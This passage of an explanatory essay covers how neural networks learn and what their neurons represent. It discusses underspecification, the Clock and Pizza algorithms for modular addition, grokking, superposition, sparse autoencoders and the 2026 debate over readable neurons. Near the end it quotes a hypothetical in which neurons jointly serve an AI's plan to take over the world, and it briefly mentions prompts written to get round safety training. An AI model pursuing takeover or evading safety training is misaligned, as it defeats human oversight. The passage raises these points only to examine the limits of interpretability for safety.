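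A flaw in the data can't explain these differences, because every copy learned from the same data. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any network that learned to diagnose those pictures as accurately as possible would have used them. With underspecification, one copy may have a defect that another lacks.

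The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was new to them than on the standard test. There were only 287 such pictures, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain the extra variation. For skin conditions, the accuracy of ten similar networks varied by more than chance would suggest on only one of the four skin types tested, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. All these networks are now old, but a much larger image model from the same study, with 86.2 per cent accuracy, showed the same pattern, so making models bigger had not removed the problem by 2020.

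### A network whose method people recovered

Nobody can say which of the many possible methods the X-ray network uses, but researchers have worked out the method of one much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. That means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Their network had a single layer, with an attention step, which brings information about the two numbers together, and 512 neurons. It received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

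The researchers found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds by rotating. Each number a becomes a point at the angle w·a, which the network represents by the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

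cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leaves the score unchanged.

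The same method works for any modulus. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. This is the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores for k = 1, for k = 2 and for both together are:

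| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either row alone picks out the right answer, but the sum does so by a wider margin because the two waves peak together only at c = 2. The margin matters much more with 113 numbers, because with k = 1 alone the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.9985. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

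### How they tested the account

The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and checked whether it behaved as their account implied. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with the values of trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts their account leaves out were slightly worsening the network's predictions. When they blocked the ten signals through which the neurons affect the scores, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

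This is an internal route in the sense used for the lamp network, and we can ask the same sort of what-if question about it. The account fits 79 neurons less well, though, and it doesn't explain why training led to those five frequencies rather than five others.

### The method formed before the scores rose

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*, and it looks as if the network suddenly learned a general method.

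Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, so they could look for traces of it in the network earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies to see how much the training answers depended on them, and separately kept only those frequencies to see how well the network performed with them alone. During the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it came to depend on them more and more, but its loss on unseen pairs hardly moved, so the test results gave little sign of the change. From 9,400 to 14,000 the memorised answers faded and test accuracy rose sharply.

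The likely reason is *weight decay*, a part of the update rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Rotation needs less total weight than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok. The designers' settings therefore helped determine which method the networks learned, even though nobody had that method in mind. However, the two measurements start from the finished method, and the researchers say they could not have used them to predict when the jump would come.

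### The same task, another algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, repeated the exercise with addition modulo 59 and found that rotation, which they call the Clock, is one of several methods a network may learn. When they set the attention step to always mix the two numbers equally, the network still put the numbers on a circle, but it worked with the midpoint between them. They call this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle.

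A clock face shows how it works. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, it takes the midpoint of the straight line between the 10 and the 3. Seen from the centre, that midpoint lies 15 degrees clockwise from the 12. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Neurons with ReLUs can do the doubling approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLUs. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which the network can do in its attention step.

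The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which lies in no direction at all, and the same goes for 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula for the scores, this shows up as an extra factor:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is zero for opposite numbers and small for nearly opposite ones. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, this formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8 per cent of the answers right with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

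The full networks are equally accurate, so testing them on the 3,481 possible sums would not show which method a network uses. When the researchers gradually changed the attention from fixed to normal, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza method to the Clock method, and wider networks switched later. An engineer who widened a network to make it more powerful could therefore change its algorithm without noticing.

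Most of the networks used neither method cleanly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The number of frequencies also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or about 56 for a modulus of 113, and one-layer transformers use far fewer.

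### Knowing the rule without foreseeing the result

The update rule fits on one line, yet nobody worked out in advance that it would lead to rotations. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call our lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training *learning opacity*. They explain it by comparing training with complex systems in nature, such as the weather or predator and prey populations, and find the same three properties in both.

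One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate this with a rule from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996. They argue that in neural networks, the recipe for drawing the starting weights matters more than the exact values drawn. They cite experiments in which changing the spread of the starting weights decided whether a network learned at all, or moved its test error by up to 12 per cent. Their argument fits scores on ordinary tests better than behaviour on other kinds of input. The 50 image classifiers shared a recipe and differed only in the random draw, yet their scores on pixelated photographs varied.

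Training also involves feedback, because the slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Suppose a network computes y = u·v·x and has to learn that an input of 1 gives 6. Any two weights whose product is 6 will do. With very small steps, training that starts from u = 1 and v = 1 ends with both near 2.45, while training that starts from u = 3 and v = 1 ends near 3.35 and 1.79. Here a formula gives the end point, because u² − v² stays constant during training. For realistic networks, researchers have no such formula for the individual weights, so they run experiments and generalise from the results.

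Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Koh and Liang in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. An engineer who looked at both training sets could not tell that they would produce different networks.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning itself, not from lack of access or human cognitive limits, so some of it may be irreducible. Their account of the source seems right about access but doubtful about cognitive limits. Someone with the code, the data and the seed has a complete description of the process, and a mind without cognitive limits could work out the result from it. People lack a shortcut, a way to predict roughly what will happen without running the whole process. Whether shortcuts exist has to be settled case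 by case. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for coarser descriptions, and research on gradient descent had already found one.

That research began with a puzzle about step size. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss behaves like ½·S·x², where x is a weight's distance from the bottom and S is the valley's curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and S is 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom with each step. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started. The weight settles only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 here, and the traditional analysis assumes that S stays below this limit in successful training.

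Jeremy Cohen and his co-authors reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that the curvature in the steepest direction rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. The loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls over time. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain why the weights don't diverge. As the weights swing more widely across a valley in the loss, the slope also pushes them towards places where the valley is less sharply curved, until the swings shrink. The usual analysis misses this because it treats the curvature as constant. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had already built a simple function that behaves this way and analysed it rigorously in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics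 with a Minimalist Example* (2022).

Cohen and colleagues then stopped trying to describe each swing and derived an equation, the *central flow*, for the path that the weights follow on average. It predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical kinds of network with good numerical accuracy. The derivation is informal and covers training on all the data at once, whereas engineers normally use small random batches. It also does not explain why the curvature rises. Still, the comparison with complex systems might lead one to give up on finding such a shortcut. However, a central flow only describes where the weights go, so someone who followed it to the end would still have to find out whether the resulting weights implement a Clock or a Pizza.

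### Why such networks work on new cases

A network that fits its training data could in principle fail on everything else, as the memorising network did for thousands of passes. Classical learning theory guards against this with bounds of roughly the following form:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + a term for capacity

Capacity measures how flexible a type of model is, for example by how well it can fit random labels. A type of model that can fit only a few patterns is unlikely to match many examples by luck, so if it does, the pattern it found is probably real.

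In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. Standard image networks learned the random labels perfectly, yet *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) recounts that such networks perform well when the labels are real. Their capacity term is as large as it can be, so the bound only places the error between 0 and 100 per cent. The inequality still holds, but the experiment showed that the explanation has to include something besides capacity, such as the structure of real data or the kind of solution that training tends to find. Modular addition is a smaller example, in which the network had the same capacity and perfect training accuracy after 1,400 passes as after 14,000, but only the later version could add.

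Almost a decade later, researchers still have no agreed general answer. Simon and colleagues are optimistic, but they call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They do see the beginnings of a theory. Some simplified networks can be solved exactly, such as those without any non-linear function, and others become tractable if one assumes infinitely wide layers. Researchers have also found empirical laws, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data. Simon and colleagues list these next to Kepler's laws, and the comparison is fair, because both predict well without explaining why. They hope for a "mechanics" of learning that predicts averages and other coarse quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. They leave the inner workings of particular networks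 to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

Others describe a more scattered field. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, and holds that questions such as how a model copes with distribution shift do not reduce to the classical ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that there are some predictable regularities, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. But Nguyen finds that they usually hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which acts on objects at the Earth's surface and also keeps the Moon in its orbit. Theory lags behind experiment even for modular addition. A year after Nanda and colleagues had described their network's algorithm, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024)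 still described a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do this task as a challenge. Researchers had found the method by examining the trained network, and could not derive from the settings that training would produce it.

### "Grown, not built"

People in the field often say that neural networks are grown, not built, and this accurately describes where their methods come from. A gardener chooses the seed, the soil and the amount of water, but doesn't decide where each branch goes. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues chose the task and the weight decay, and training produced the rotations. Networks trained in the same way may also differ, as the 50 image classifiers did, just as plants grown in the same conditions may.

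The method that training produces is not beyond our understanding just because nobody chose it. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things, which nobody built, and they work under worse conditions. Researchers can train the same network twice, record every weight as it changes, and replace a neuron's activity with the value of a formula to see whether the network still works. A botanist can't do the equivalent with a tree. For a network trained on modular addition, such experiments were enough to recover the method.

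A network can also look more mysterious than it is because of how people examine it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the choice of analysis made modular multiplication seem to require a messier algorithm than addition, with nearly all frequencies in use. If every number is written as a power of one base, multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the same remainder that 2 × 6 = 12 leaves when divided by 7. When the analysis of a one-layer transformer arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies stood out, as they do for addition, and the network turned out to be doing addition on a circle.

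All of these successes involve tiny networks and tasks whose mathematics people already knew. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a single layer, and they recognised the sines and cosines because they already knew trigonometry. No textbook lists the possible methods for the X-ray network, and an investigator would first have to find out what its neurons respond to.

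## What the internal states stand for

The X-ray network produces a long list of activations for every scan. Before asking what they stand for, an investigator has to decide what to treat as a unit. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1. The investigator could describe this as 3 of whatever the first neuron stands for and 1 of whatever the second stands for. But (3, 1) is also 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), which is 2 of a pattern in which both neurons are active and 1 of a pattern in which their activations have opposite signs. Both descriptions are exact, and the two numbers alone are not enough to choose between them. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, could correspond to a single neuron or to a pattern across neurons.

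The natural first guess is that each neuron stands for one thing. The network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron a unit of computation, though not necessarily a unit of meaning. The guess is correct for the lamp network, but for several years it seemed to be wrong for larger networks.

### Why neurons looked like the wrong units

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had built in 2014. They looked at pictures that strongly activated a neuron to find out what it responds to. Many neurons had simple descriptions, such as a curve at a certain angle. But one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and they called neurons that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*. They also found a car feature whose signal seemed to spread,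 in the next layer, across neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They inferred that the network had stored the car feature in neurons with spare capacity.

A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, undermines any explanation that relies on it. If a neuron that responds to both cats and cars has an activation of 5 and sends it to a later neuron through a weight of 0.8, we know that the later neuron receives 4 from it, but not whether a cat or a car caused the activation.

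Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Cammarata showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron fire, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The team scored each explanation by how closely the predictions followed the real activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result that year when they rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One neuron in a small model of this kind responded to academic citations, English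 dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Fitting three features into two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network that has more features to represent than it has neurons gives each feature its own combination of neurons and lets the combinations overlap. Take two neurons and three features, A, B and C. We can treat the two activations as a point in a plane and give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

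A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can compute how much of a feature is present by multiplying each coordinate of the point by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the results for A, B and C are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two negative numbers are interference from the overlap, and a ReLU removes them, which leaves (1, 0, 0). The network has therefore recovered the values of all three features exactly after passing them through two neurons.

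This works only while one feature is present at a time. If A and B are both present, the point is A + B = (0.5, 0.87), the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the ReLU turns them into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right two features but at half their strength. If B is half as strong as A, the readings are (0.75, 0, −0.75), and B is not detected. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel, and every reading is zero.

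Whether the overlap is worth having depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others and always at strength 1. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and always reported C as absent would have an expected squared error of p. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so

expected error = 0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3 · p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

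For p = 0.01, ignoring C gives an error of 0.01 and the triangle gives an error of 0.00015, about 66 times less. For p = 0.5, the triangle gives an error of 0.56 and ignoring C gives 0.5, so the overlap no longer helps. Most things a language model might need to represent, such as Korean text or the city of Denver, are absent from nearly every passage it reads, so a small p is the realistic case.

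Overlap is also less of a problem in larger networks. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can be at right angles to one another, but two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. A layer of 1,000 neurons could therefore hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training actually finds such arrangements. They built small networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to restore it:

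h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. The loss is the squared error, with errors counting more on features that the researchers designated as more important. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features with only two numbers. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, networks had to compute the absolute value of each feature rather than just store it, and they also developed polysemantic neurons when the features were rare.

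Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition, at least when features are rare and neurons are few. But the researchers had made up the features, so they could compare the network with a correct list, which nobody has for a real network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have used rare, uncorrelated features. In real text, features often occur together, as nurses and hospitals do. If A and B in the triangle are each present in 1 per cent of inputs but always together, the expected error rises from 0.00015 to about 0.005.

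Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. In the triangle, the first neuron responds to all three features. But suppose there are two neurons and only two features, which lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). There is room for both features and they don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both because the features are at an angle to the neurons.

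### Undoing the overlap

If overlapping patterns are the problem, an obvious remedy is to find the patterns. Researchers try to do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. From a list of activations x it computes a list of strengths s, and from those it tries to rebuild x:

s = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·s + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is one direction in the space of activations, and there are usually many more columns than neurons. Training minimises

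‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(s1 + s2 + s3 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which favours rebuilding each x from only a few directions, and λ sets how much this counts. (Researchers hold the columns of D at length 1, since otherwise long columns with tiny strengths would make the penalty meaningless.)

The triangle shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder with columns along the two axes would rebuild B from 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", at a penalty of 1.37λ. With a column along B, the penalty is only λ, so training tends to favour the true direction. Training can also favour false directions, because the description with the smallest penalty need not be the one that the network uses. The sum of A and B has length 1, so on inputs that have both, a single column for "A and B together" has a penalty of λ, while the two true columns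 have a penalty of 2λ. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may return the combination, although the network built it from two parts.

The first results were encouraging. In the small Anthropic model, the median direction scored 12 on the scale on which the median neuron had scored 0. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison (2025) then trained sparse autoencoders on both trained transformers and transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. They compared the usual scores, which measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how well a language model can explain its directions. In many settings the scores were similar. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on much of its input. A direction that is active whenever the current word is "bank" is easy to explain, and it can exist in a network that has never computed anything useful about banks.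 A high score by itself is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has recovered something the model learned, though the finding does not show that autoencoders recover nothing from trained models.

Much of the early optimism had gone by 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Teams that mapped the same model produced different maps. A direction labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

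### The claim that neurons were readable all along

Some researchers have returned to analyzing neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a language model's computation as sparsely with its neurons as with the directions from a sparse autoencoder. They could therefore trace circuits without first training an autoencoder.

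On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that he and his colleagues had misread their best-known examples in 2020. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had looked at the pictures for the cat and car neuron hundreds of times, but when he finally spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common, he saw a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

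Cammarata also withdrew the dog circuit. If the network had been storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should use that combination to detect the car. He reports that none does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

His most informative evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He made the kind of architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one. He found instead that neurons in small networks cover broader categories,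 such as many kinds of car, and that larger networks have separate neurons for particular kinds. The two hypotheses predict different results here, whereas both are consistent with the cat and car pictures. But the result depends on his judgement of what makes a neuron coherent, and it concerns a network that classifies photographs.

His own explanation for most of the remaining cases is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires new uses related to its earlier ones as it develops. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary mixture. Other neurons only appear to respond to a mixture. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes the case of a neuron that responded to "pr" but also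 to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

For language models, he gives figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts *poles*, each of which is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums, so unlike a ReLU neuron it can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the two signs may correspond to different things. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

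This 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard had all changed. For a fairer comparison, Cammarata examined GPT-2 XL again with current AI tools. He judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. The sampling error is about 4 points either way. The network has not changed since 2023, so the increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools or a looser standard, but the figures do not show how much comes from each.

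### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to a single subject depends on the weakest activation one tries to explain. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether that is one subject or three. The share also depends on the tool. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to some unrelated subjects until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined some small sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact share matters less than why the same neuron responds to different things.

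Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. He thinks the essay's idea of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

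The objection is serious because a vague enough description will cover any two things. Cats and cars, for example, are both found in streets. A description is useful only if it rules things out, so that people can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to a new input. "V shape" does fairly well by this test. It implies that the neuron should respond to the corner of a pool table but not to a ball, which nobody would have guessed from "cats and cars".

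Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), applied tests of this kind to the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. To find out how many neurons matter at any one time, the team first kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. An investigator can therefore ignore most weak activations most of the time, which gives some support to Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong ones.

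They then asked how many jobs a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given occasion and which later ones use its output, and grouped occasions with similar connections into *modes*. A mode is a better definition of a job than a shared theme in the texts that activate the neuron, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron rather than on which texts a reader finds similar. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

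Finally, AI agents described each neuron in ordinary language. To test the descriptions, the team had a second model use them alone to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. But the task was fairly easy, because the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. A description that just said "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather.

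In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. For example, if disabling a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect guesses would lower it by 0.08, the model's guesses would lower it by about 0.058. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions are more than summaries of examples the agents had already seen.

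All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests a demanding standard, that an explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. It proposes testing explanations on nonsense, on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, and on prompts written to get round a model's safety training. People want to read a model's internals partly to anticipate its behaviour in such cases, and a description that works on ordinary web pages may fail there. For example, someone who had tested the Colorado neuron only on travel writing would not know about the tornadoes.

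### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work starts from what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron contributes when it fires. Each layer of a transformer reads a shared list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and adds to those numbers. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its activation. For example, a neuron with the output vector (2, −1) adds (6, −3) when its activation is 3 and (−2, 1) when its activation is −1.

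Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate an output vector into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that measure how much a small change at one stage affects a later one. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to estimate which concepts a vector represents at a given layer.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron can look polysemantic if it is judged only by these two topics. An earlier automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, does not mention the name.

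In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The 1 per cent figure is reassuring, but the J-lens, the method behind it, is still changing. In an informal update in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some text positions add enough noise to the J-lens to corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version.

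The three studies counted different things.

| | What they counted | What passes as one job | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main theme, with related offshoots | About 90 per cent |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One mode, or one that has nearly all of the effect | A majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron's output | No two unrelated concepts at the same moment | About 99 per cent or more |

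A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the John neuron has two functions when judged by the texts that activate it, but only one when judged by what it adds. The three percentages therefore measure different quantities. Still, all three, together with the retrained image networks, make it hard to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata's evidence counts against superposition as the reason neurons looked unreadable, but it does not rule out overlapping features in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so nearly 459,000 neurons add their outputs to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. Unless a great many neurons add the same few things, their contributions must overlap in the stream, however readable each neuron is.

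### A dictionary and an answer

Even if Cammarata turns out to be right and someone publishes a correct description of every neuron in the X-ray network, those descriptions would leave out how the network combines its parts, and its answer depends on that. For example, we already have complete descriptions of h1 and h2 in the lamp network. Both stay correct if we change the last weight, but the network then computes something else.

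Nanda makes a similar point about safety in the Hindustan Times article. He says it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, though neither neuron's description would alarm anyone who read it separately.

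The number of neurons involved makes such combinations hard to study. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test from one model to 23. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other families tested that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though only about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite.

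Reading 286,000 entries at one per second would take more than three days and cover only one token of a reply that may contain hundreds. This counts against the hope that readable neurons would make a large model easy to follow, although it is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, which the group has yet to test. The figure is probably too high for many practical questions, because it includes everything the model needs to predict text about as well as before. Explaining why the model wrote one particular name may require far fewer neurons.

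The group also questions how far the original result extends. Goodfire's test left out one expert, which handles every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model Goodfire used, which they note sorts tokens differently.

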